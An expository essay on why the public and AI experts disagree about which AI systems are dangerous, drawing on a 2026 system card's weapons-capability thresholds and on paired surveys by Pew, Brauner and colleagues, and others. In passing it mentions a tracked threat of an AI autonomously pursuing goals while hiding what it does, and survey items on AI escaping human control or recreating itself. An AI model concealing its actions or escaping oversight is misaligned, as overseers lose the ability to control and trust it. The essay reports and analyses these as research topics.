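# Why the public and experts disagree about which AI systems are dangerous

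## Who is being compared, and three ways to say which AI is dangerous

The general public and the specialists who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, and the specialists also disagree with one another. A common explanation is that the two groups have different machines in mind. On this account, lay people reserve their serious fears for a "real" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and regard today's chatbots as something else. Specialists supposedly see danger growing gradually as systems improve. This hypothesis may be wrong, and testing it requires care with the words "dangerous" and "expert", which each have several meanings.

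A case from September 2026 shows the first difficulty. The American company Anthropic published a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safeguards, for a new version of its language model Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers, among other topics, whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company found "modest capability gains" over its earlier models.

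The evidence behind that phrase was mixed. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while two earlier models scored 0.55 and 0.59. Biologists who had tried both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero for usefulness. In a separate exercise, biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of plant specialists.

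Suppose three people read all this and accept every number.

The first reader asks whether the model is AGI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reserves the term in its briefing *AGI* for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 "not close to substituting" for its own researchers and engineers, so this reader concludes that it is not AGI and stops reading the card. A rise from 0.55 to 0.58 on a virology test cannot change that conclusion, because it does not change what kind of system the model is. A looser definition of AGI could. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes many rival definitions among specialists, and by one of them ChatGPT was already an "emerging" AGI in 2023.

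The second reader asks how capable the model is. Anthropic uses two capability levels. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower level but judged that it falls short of the higher, because its ideas are weak, its strategic judgment is poor, and it tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. This reader concludes that the model is probably a little more dangerous than the last one, but not yet a new class of threat.

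Version 5.2 came out two months later. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached the higher level. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked how high the number would have to be to change it. That is a fair complaint about anyone who reasons as the second reader does, because each step is small and somebody has to choose the point at which the steps add up to a danger.

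The third reader asks who will use the model, and for what. Anthropic released the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block hazardous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the next version. The first two readers would judge Fable and Mythos as one system, while the third would judge them separately. A commentary on the earlier release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, argues that, apart from the filters, the main protection is that few people feel driven to create or use a deadly pathogen. If so, much of the danger depends on facts about people that no test of the model will reveal.

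### Kind, degree and use

The first reader draws a *line by kind*, calling a system dangerous because it has some trait, such as autonomy, consciousness or general intelligence. The second draws a *line by degree*, calling a system dangerous once a measured quantity, such as capability, passes a chosen level. The third draws a *line by use*, judging a system by what people do with it or where they deploy it.

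The three ways can be combined, and Anthropic uses all of them in one definition. One of the threats it tracks is an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and hide what it is doing. Reliance and access are matters of use, autonomy is a trait, and "moderate" is a degree. Individuals also combine them. According to the essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus still doubted that language models were real intelligence but grew more worried about them, largely because OpenAI and Microsoft had deployed them so fast. Judging the models only by kind would have given him no reason to worry more.

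Kind and degree also overlap. METR defines AGI as a very high level of ability over a very wide range of work, which a developer could reach by small steps. METR also notes that earlier systems could pose the risks it lists for AGI "to lesser degrees". A person draws a line by kind when they treat a trait as either present or absent and give little weight to anything short of it.

Arguments about where to draw the lines also use several other terms. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers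 use for decimals. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second will perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Training compute is convenient for drawing a line by degree because a developer can count it before testing the model, but it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

### Who counts as an expert

The lay public are people without professional or research training in AI. Pollsters usually reach them through a national sample. AI experts are, in practice, the people a survey's designers selected on the basis of their work in AI, and designers have used quite different selection methods.

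Most large surveys of experts recruit people who publish. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The researchers had all published in 2022 at one of five leading machine-learning and AI conferences or in one journal. A survey that asks the public and experts the same questions, as this one did, is a *paired survey*. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers responded, which could bias the results if those with strong views were more likely to reply. The team tried to limit this problem by paying respondents the equivalent of 50 dollars and telling invitees only that the survey was about AI. The sampling frame came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed people who had published at the same six venues.

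Earlier surveys in this family give some idea of who is missing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had a response rate of 21% and ruled out large bias from the demographic traits it measured. It also cautioned that its sample of conference authors represented machine learning and not AI as a whole, and suggested that later surveys include robotics and the cognitive sciences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contacted all 2,652 authors from two conferences held in 2018. Those who replied had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work) than those who didn't, and were more likely to work in universities. The paper reported no worrying level of bias overall. But companies train most frontier models, so a sample that leans towards universities will tend to miss some of the people closest to those systems.

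People who publish in machine learning know how to build or analyse models, but they may not have studied how models cause harm. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to AI safety concepts and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. Learning about safety may make people concerned, but it could equally be that concerned people choose to read about safety. Safety researchers, who work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, know the arguments best. But many presumably chose the job because they already found the arguments convincing, and their careers depend on the subject. Industry engineers have the opposite interest, since their pay depends on the success of the systems they would be calling dangerous. They may also have used models that nobody outside the company has seen.

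Forecasters are another kind of expert. They are skilled at putting probabilities on future events but may know little about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders, who have the strongest commercial interest, were slightly too optimistic. But a good record of predicting how fast AI improves is only weak evidence of good judgment about how much harm it does.

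Survey results can depend on which experts are asked, because a group may share an outlook. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from more than a decade ago whose respondents included attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI and members of a Greek association for published AI researchers. Most of the conference attendees did no technical work, and they often distrusted large claims of easy progress. An average across such groups depends partly on how many people from each responded. Readers therefore learn little from a headline about what "experts" think unless they know whether those experts were academics, engineers, safety researchers or forecasters.

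### Four measures that reports confuse

Even when it is clear which groups are being compared, "more concerned about AI" can mean at least four things. A survey may measure how likely people think a harm is, how bad they think it would be, how worried they feel, or what they want done. The same person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may want a ban because they consider that risk far too high, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose new rules because they think the rules would not work.

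Experts' answers also depend on which measure is used. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. Severity ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in damage. If governments and companies took no further precautions, false information and AI with dangerous capabilities had nearly the same mean severity, at 3.44 and 3.49. Yet the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The severity score averages the levels of harm, weighted by the probability experts gave each level, so it combines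 how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A risk that will very probably do moderate harm can therefore score as high as one that will probably do little harm but might do a great deal.

Ranking the risks by concern produced yet another order. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance and unsafe use came 8th of 24, although it had come 20th for severity. The experts had rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the full list, so the gap may come from people worrying about subjects they know less well. It may also come from harms that the severity scale doesn't capture.

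People can agree on what should be done about AI while disagreeing about its risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of American voters with AI experts in which both groups favoured regulation, but the voters thought society-wide risks more likely and more damaging. From that one study, a reporter could truthfully write that the public and experts agree about AI, or that they disagree. Some researchers use separate questions for each measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard, covers how great the risk is, how confident people are in their answer, and how high a priority reducing it should be.

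### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the lay public draws the line by kind and AI experts draw it by degree. Testing this requires comparing each person's judgments of many systems, since an overall level of worry cannot confirm it. A researcher could describe a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and ask people how dangerous each one is. The researcher could then give one system autonomy or consciousness without changing its abilities. People who draw the line by kind should rate the original systems about equally and the one with the added trait much higher. People who draw it by degree should give higher ratings as capability increases, and the trait should add little. If ratings change mainly when the researcher changes who is using the system, people are drawing the line by use. A survey that asks only about "AI" cannot show any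 of these patterns, because the researcher does not know which system each respondent has in mind.

The public half of the hypothesis would be less plausible if lay people saw serious danger in systems they regard as ordinary software, or if their ratings climbed steadily with capability. The expert half would be less plausible if many experts treated AGI or autonomy as a sharp break, or judged mainly by use. A study by Saeri and colleagues already gives some reason to doubt the expert half. It had one category for people who use AI to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and another for dangerous AI capabilities, whether the harm comes through misuse, accident or a system with the wrong goals. Experts gave the two the same mean severity, 3.49, and almost the same chance of catastrophe, 21.0% and 21.5%. The categories overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, but nothing in those figures suggests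 that the experts think about degree and neglect use.

Both halves of the hypothesis could also be true without explaining the disagreement, which might come from something else, such as how far people trust AI companies or how much they expect to gain from AI. The direction of the gap helps test the hypothesis. If lay people fear only AGI while experts see danger in every increment, the public should be less worried than experts about any system short of AGI, and the two groups should be closer when asked about AGI itself. The voters in the American comparison were more alarmed than the experts, which counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because the voters may have had AGI in mind when they answered.

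## Surveys that put the same questions to the public and to experts

In the comparison mentioned above, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), American voters were more alarmed about AI than the experts were. In most later paired surveys, the public also expects more harm from AI than the people who work on it do. But the gap is close to 40 percentage points on some questions and disappears on others, and on a few the experts are more worried.

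### Concern, excitement and regulation

The most widely quoted comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 from a standing panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. It weighted their answers to match the population on education, party, race and other traits.

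Finding the experts was harder because nobody keeps a register of them. Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 and 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and looked for the email addresses of those living in the United States. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them took the survey after confirming that their work concerned AI. Pew could not weight their answers because there are no authoritative figures on who makes up the field, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

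These are some of the answers that McClain and colleagues collected:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally more than benefit them | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
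| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

Pew asked people whether they were more excited than concerned about AI, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among the experts, 47% were more excited and 15% more concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. About 38% of each group took neither side. These results show that experts are much more excited about AI, but not that they are less concerned in any absolute sense. An AI researcher who worries a lot about misuse but loves the work might well answer "equally" or "more excited", and would then not be counted as concerned.

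When Pew asked about specific worries, the public and the experts differed on some but not others. The public was far more concerned about lost jobs and lost human contact. The two groups were about equally concerned about bias and inaccurate information, and impersonation and the misuse of personal data were common worries in both. The experts may worry less about job losses because they have less reason to fear for their own livelihoods; 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. They may share the public's concern about bias and inaccuracy because they study these faults in their work.

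The two groups agree on regulation even though they see the next 20 years very differently. Most people in both groups thought the government was more likely to do too little than too much, and most (62% of the public and 53% of the experts) had little confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. Among the public, majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) worried more about too little regulation. But people who share this worry may want different rules. Someone who wants a law against fake videos and someone who wants to halt the training of larger models would both say that the government is likely to fall short.

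### How large a risk looks and how much it counts

People who call a technology dangerous may mean that its risks are large, or that its risks matter more than its benefits. A person can think driving is risky and still consider cars good overall. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues tried to separate how large people think a risk is from how much it affects their overall judgement. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

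The team surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers, most of whom lived in Germany. Each respondent saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do or be within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely each statement was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall, which the team called the statement's value. Respondents answered on six-point scales, which the team converted to scores from −100 to +100, so one step equals 40 points.

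On average, the public gave the statements a risk score of 35 and the experts gave them 19, a difference of less than half a step on the rating scale. The public rated the statements' benefit at −5 and the experts rated it at +15. Both groups rated the overall value negatively, the public at −20 and the experts at −4.

To estimate the weights, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and fitted an equation for each group that predicts overall value from risk and benefit. With ratings running from −1 to +1, the equations are:

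Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the equation predicts that this person's overall judgement will be 3.6 points lower. For two experts, the predicted difference is only about 2 points. Perceived benefit affects the overall judgement about three times as much as perceived risk among experts, and about twice as much among the public. The authors conclude that experts discount risk more heavily.

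However, the weights explain very little of the difference in overall judgement. If we put the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation, the result is −20, almost exactly what the public's own equation gives. The experts' lower weight on risk makes their judgement more favourable, but their equation also starts from a more negative constant, and the two nearly cancel. The public is more negative about AI mainly because it sees less benefit in it, and also because it sees more risk. Depending on which group's weights we use, the gap in perceived benefit accounts for 13 or 14 points of the difference in overall value, and the gap in perceived risk for between 3 and 6.

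There is also some doubt about whether experts discount risk. The equations above compare people with one another. Brauner and colleagues also compared the 71 statements with one another, to test whether a group judges a statement more negatively when it considers that statement riskier. The weights on risk were then nearly equal, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. So experts who see a lot of risk in AI generally are not much more negative about it than their colleagues, but experts mark down a risky application about as severely as the public does. The comparison between statements is more relevant to which AI systems people find dangerous.

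### The scenarios that divide the groups

The two groups ranked the 71 statements in a similar order. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They disagreed much more about how high or low the ratings should be. The table shows some of the largest gaps Brauner and colleagues found, along with several statements relevant to AGI, with figures rounded to whole numbers.

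| Within ten years, AI... | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts according to moral concepts | 6 | 34 | 46 | −14 |
| makes society more sustainable | −31 | 7 | 67 | 8 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 39 | −15 |
| flies and lands airplanes by itself | −13 | 37 | 44 | −7 |
| explains its decisions | −51 | 11 | 52 | 6 |
| helps people have better relationships | −31 | 33 | 6 | −32 |
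| is more intelligent than humans | 16 | 49 | −4 | −22 |
| has its own consciousness | 27 | 51 | −23 | −37 |
| favours certain groups of people | 62 | 38 | −59 | −33 |
| becomes a tool for criminals | 78 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |

The public and experts differed most about the value of AI that acts morally and AI that makes society more sustainable. On perceived risk, they differed most about AI that improves relationships and AI that explains its decisions. These disagreements are strange because most of the statements describe AI doing something good, and it is hard to see why an AI that explains its decisions should be a personal risk at all. Many lay respondents probably reacted to the word "AI" and carried that reaction over to the rest of the statement. Brauner and colleagues accept that quick ratings of short statements capture feelings more than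 considered judgements.

The results fit badly with the idea that lay people mainly fear a "real" AGI. The public considered a conscious or superhumanly intelligent AI risky, and much riskier than the experts did. But it gave higher risk scores to threats that mostly concern how AI is used: criminal misuse (68), surveillance of private life (67), AI in warfare (66), AI administering justice (65) and AI deciding whom to hire or fire (58). If the hypothesis were right, the public should also be calmer than experts about ordinary automation. Instead, it was more worried than the experts by 50 points about self-flying planes and by 47 about self-driving cars, compared with 33 for AI that is more intelligent than humans.

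The experts' answers don't fit what the hypothesis predicts about them either. Three of the statements form a rough series of increasing capability: AI learns faster than humans, is ahead of humans in its abilities, and is more intelligent than humans. The experts' risk scores for these were 9, 10 and 16, and the public's were 35, 43 and 49. The public's scores therefore rose more clearly with capability, although the researchers didn't design these statements as a series and a respondent might order them differently. Experts were more worried by statements that described AI escaping human control (44), recreating itself (60) or being used harmfully. They saw more risk than the public in 17 of the 71 statements, including those about AI that favours certain groups, writes news by itself, watches people in public or divides society.

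In their discussion, Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, dividing society or regarding humans as a threat, but their table of results shows that experts felt more negative about all three. Both groups rated human extinction as unlikely, but experts gave it a lower likelihood score (−76) than the public did (−20).

The value ratings for extinction also reveal a weakness in the data. The public's average was only −43, so many people did not choose the most negative answer. Some may have taken the statement figuratively, and others may have clicked through quickly for the payment of about one euro. The public's ratings were generally closer together than the experts', which the paper interprets as a sign that experts make finer distinctions. But inattentive answers would also pull the public's averages towards the middle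 and make experts look more extreme in both directions.

The risk scores also seem to mix probability with severity. Experts gave AI destroying humanity a lower score (31) than AI knowing their secrets (42), presumably because they thought extinction so unlikely. Each respondent saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. If their ratings of a single statement varied as much as their ratings did overall, the margin of error on an expert average is around 25 points. The gaps over airplanes and moral behaviour are well outside that margin, but many of the smaller ones are not.

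### What people notice without a list

Pew and Brauner's team gave people the risks to rate, so their results can't show which risks people would have thought of on their own. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans in August 2025 to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso in one of 24 situations, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Half read only the situation and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe containing nuts, and rated how likely something similar was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

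Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly mentioned problems a user can see on the screen. Some 28% of answers described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% described hallucination, where a model makes up false information. Few people mentioned malicious use, or developers collecting and using data in objectionable ways, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. But participants evidently recognised misuse when they read about it. When Li and colleagues described failures for them, they generally considered the ones caused by users more likely than other kinds, and everyone who read about students having the chatbot write their essays thought it very likely.

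Participants may have known about risks they didn't mention, because each described only one failure in one situation. Someone asked what could go wrong with a recipe for an allergic friend will sensibly talk about nuts, even if they also know about the copyright disputes over training data. Most of the situations also put the participant in the role of the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged people from thinking of users as the source of harm. The sample was also unusual, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey from the same year. The few participants who used no generative AI brought up data collection more often, and one of them called the technology a product of theft.

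The experts in this study checked the answer key. Eight specialists in responsible AI each looked at 12 of the 24 situations, so four specialists saw each one. They chose the type of failure that best explained each situation, using a list that members of the research team had compiled in earlier work. Then they read the team's explanation and reported whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed in 21 situations. The team settled the other three by discussion and moved two to a different type.

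This is a reasonable way to check that a situation illustrates what its designers intended, but a weak standard for what the public ought to know. The experts chose from a list someone else had written, after reading someone else's reasons, and they still disagreed about some cases. One was unsure when any use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as "unanticipated". The list also had gaps. It had no category for poor or unsatisfactory output, the most common answer from lay people, so Li and colleagues had to add one. They had also left the resources that AI consumes out of the scenarios, yet nearly 12% of participants raised environmental harm when explaining their opinion of AI's impact. Researchers who score lay answers only against an expert list will miss harms that the experts overlooked.

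The experts also did not answer the same question as the participants. If they had been asked what could go wrong with a recipe, they might have said "hallucination" too. The study therefore can't measure a gap between the groups, and it isn't strictly a paired survey.

It does offer some evidence about how lay people decide which AI systems are dangerous. Two of the situations involved a lapse of common sense. In one, the chatbot overlooked Kenya when listing African countries that begin with K, and in the other it put nuts in a nut-free recipe. Participants worried about false beliefs in the trivia case and bodily injury in the recipe case. They named similar consequences whether or not they had read about a specific failure, so the situation itself was enough to suggest the harm. These answers are consistent with people judging AI by its use. But the researchers never made Waso more capable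 or more autonomous, so participants had little chance to respond to anything else.

### Limits of the comparison

Differences between the answers of "experts" and "the public" may have little to do with expertise. People who think well of AI are more likely to build a career in it, and the results also depend on which experts reply. Brauner and colleagues recruited their expert sample by emailing about 450 researchers, including people from their own academic networks, and asking them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge. The main comparison also doesn't adjust for gender or age, although the expert group was 78% male with a median age of 36.5 and the public sample was 48% male with a median age of 51.

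The makeup of an expert sample can noticeably change the results. In the Pew survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, against 36% of the female experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%, so the gender mix can't explain the gap between experts and the public. A four-point difference, like the one over inaccurate information, could easily come from who happened to reply.

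The word "AI" causes more trouble for the hypothesis under test. When McClain and colleagues asked about jobs in general, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The experts may have been thinking of self-driving trucks and the public may not, but McClain and colleagues did not ask about this. Answers about AI and jobs in general were a poor guide to what the same people would say about a particular job.

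How concretely a question describes risks also affects the answers. Participants in Li and colleagues' study thought most of the failures and harms in its scenarios were likely, whereas Tolsdorf and colleagues, who described risks more abstractly, had found that people thought most risks unlikely. The age of the data adds uncertainty. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still took its comparison of the public and experts from Pew's 2024 surveys. Those respondents could not have been thinking of the models released in the following two years.

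Hardly any questions in these surveys specify a system. Even "AI is more intelligent than humans" leaves open what the system can do, who controls it and what it has access to. A respondent who calls it risky may be imagining a conscious machine, a slightly better chatbot or a powerful tool controlled by a dictator, and would give the same score in each case. The paired survey on subjective experience did, however, ask both groups about a defined trait.

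## What the public takes AI and AGI to be, and which traits it finds dangerous

In the essay *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that machine learning specialists and the public picture different things when they answer questions about AI. Specialists think of the systems they know, and they scoff at warnings that AI could wipe out humanity because they can't imagine any of those systems doing so. The public thinks of the AIs of fiction, which have goals and act on them, so people are horrified to hear that companies are building machines smarter than humans.

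If Herd is right, this would explain why the public is more worried than the experts in most paired surveys. Herd uses "real AGI" to mean a different kind of system, one with agency, goals and persistence as well as intelligence. METR's definition concerns only how much expert work a system can do, so a system that did excellent work on any task people gave it but had no aims of its own could be AGI for METR but not for Herd. Herd thinks most people are calm about chatbots because chatbots lack these extra traits, and that public opinion could shift suddenly once machines acquire them.

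Herd offers little evidence for the contrast between specialists and the public. Herd recalls it from a remark by Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the risks of AI, but could not find the original. In a footnote, Herd cites personal conversations instead and narrows the claim to people who have hardly thought about AI at all. These people picture the machines of fiction, Herd writes, while educated people often think of deepfakes and biased algorithms they have read about in the news.

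### What comes to mind first

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% mentioned chatbots, either in general or by brand name. Another 7% named AI images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In total, 42% thought of software that produces text or pictures, about five times the 8% who mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. About a quarter gave no answer or one that fitted none of Pew's categories.

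Herd's suggestion therefore poorly describes what most Americans take "AI" to mean. The people who think first of robots also cannot account for much of the worry. In the same survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly. Even if that group included everyone who thought first of robots or fiction, about 55% of adults would still hold this view while thinking first of something else. Similarly, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, so at least 32% of adults expected this without thinking first of robots or fiction.

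Herd could reply that Pew asked the wrong question, because the essay is about how people react when told that companies are building machines smarter than humans, and Pew asked only about "AI". People who think of existing systems when asked about AI may still be afraid of such machines. Pew also put the question only to the public, so its results don't show whether specialists picture existing systems.

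But the people Herd describes in the footnote are becoming rarer. The share of US adults who had heard nothing at all about AI fell from 15% in December 2022 to 3% in February 2026, and 49% now use chatbots. Familiarity with ordinary AI does not seem to reassure people. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, yet Gottfried and colleagues found these younger adults more likely to expect it to have a negative effect on society and on them personally.

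Fewer than 0.5% of respondents thought first of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. When Herd wrote the essay, language models seemed "clearly non-agentic". Developers have since built agents from them, so products now on sale have some of the traits that Herd thought would change people's reactions. If some people do consider autonomy the dangerous trait, they may not realise how close existing products have come to it.

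### People who think AGI is already here

According to the hypothesis, lay people reserve their serious fears for AGI. This assumes they think AGI has not arrived, but many think it has. The evidence comes mainly from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run several times since 2021. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 20% of US adults in 2023 said that some existing AI was sentient, and about 30% said that AGI already existed. The median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years.

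In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 adults to guess how many years it would take for someone to create "the first artificial general intelligence". They left the term undefined to see how people responded to it without a researcher's definition, so each respondent could interpret it in their own way. The median forecast of two years also excludes anyone who answered that AGI would never happen.

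The researchers defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. They defined "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with examples including robots, virtual copies of human brains, and computer programs that solve problems. Respondents who had just read about virtual copies of brains may have pictured something much closer to fiction than Pew's respondents did.

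A poll from the same year gives similar results for AGI. Public First, a British polling company, surveyed 2,052 US adults in March 2023. The resulting report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), gives the share who thought human-level AGI already existed as 28% in its summary and 21% in its main text. The 28% probably leaves out people who answered "don't know". The report also gives two figures for the share who saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, 19% and 26%, which differ by almost the same ratio, and it explains that the 26% covers only people who expressed an opinion.

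People's standards for AGI were not very demanding, which helps explain why so many thought it had arrived by early 2023. When Dupont and colleagues asked what it would take for an AI to match human intelligence, the most common answer, at 47%, was holding a conversation with a person, which ChatGPT could already do. Creativity (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%) came next. When the pollsters asked which animal's intelligence was closest to that of the most advanced AI, 29% chose a human adult and only 10% chose a dog. Some people now rate AI above most humans. A YouGov poll asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of 14 people, including themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more respondents placed above AI than below it.

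If people think AGI is already here, their attitude to current systems can't come from the thought that "this isn't AGI yet." They may have decided that ChatGPT was AGI and become alarmed, or decided that AGI had turned out to be fairly harmless.

As of 2023, this argument applies to only between a fifth and a third of Americans, and it depends on what they meant by "artificial general intelligence". Some of them probably took the term to mean AI in general. They could still be waiting for the machine that Herd calls real AGI, without having a name for it.

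They might be waiting for sentience instead, since fewer people think it has arrived. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a later AIMS survey, from November and December 2024, in which 17% of US adults believed sentient AI existed, 45% believed it did not and 38% were unsure. The share who believed it existed had been about the same in 2021, so ChatGPT and three years of rapid progress did not persuade more people that AI could feel. But people came to see AI as more threatening between 2021 and 2023, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*. This suggests that fear of AI does not depend mainly on believing that sentient machines exist. A weaker link is still possible, because people's average ratings of AI's mental capacities rose over the same two years.

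Other research has found far more belief in conscious AI. In a University of Waterloo announcement of her study, the psychologist Clara Colombatto says that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the general public. Her result and the AIMS result can both be right, because her majority consists of people who attributed some degree of consciousness to systems like ChatGPT, while AIMS respondents had to choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure". Someone who suspects that ChatGPT is slightly conscious would be in Colombatto's majority but might well answer "not sure" in the AIMS survey. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 55% answered either "yes" or "not sure".

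### Whether a machine that feels is more dangerous

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the May 2024 survey, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and US adults whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. None of the polls above asked whether a machine with a particular trait would be more dangerous than one without it.

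Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% among the researchers. The rest of each group, a little over a quarter, took neither side or didn't know. Only about half of each sample rated this statement, because each respondent saw seven of the 14. Even so, the researchers' average agreement was significantly lower than the public's.

This is the best evidence that lay people treat a trait as a source of danger. It is also evidence that many researchers do, since nearly twice as many agreed as disagreed. If experts judged danger purely by degree, as the hypothesis supposes, a system's feelings should not matter to them once they know what it can do.

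However, the statement only compares two kinds of system, so agreeing with it doesn't show how dangerous a respondent thinks either one is. Someone who thinks chatbots are already a menace could agree that a chatbot that could feel would be worse, and so could someone who thinks chatbots are harmless. Only the second person thinks one kind is dangerous and the other isn't, and the survey results don't show which view a respondent holds.

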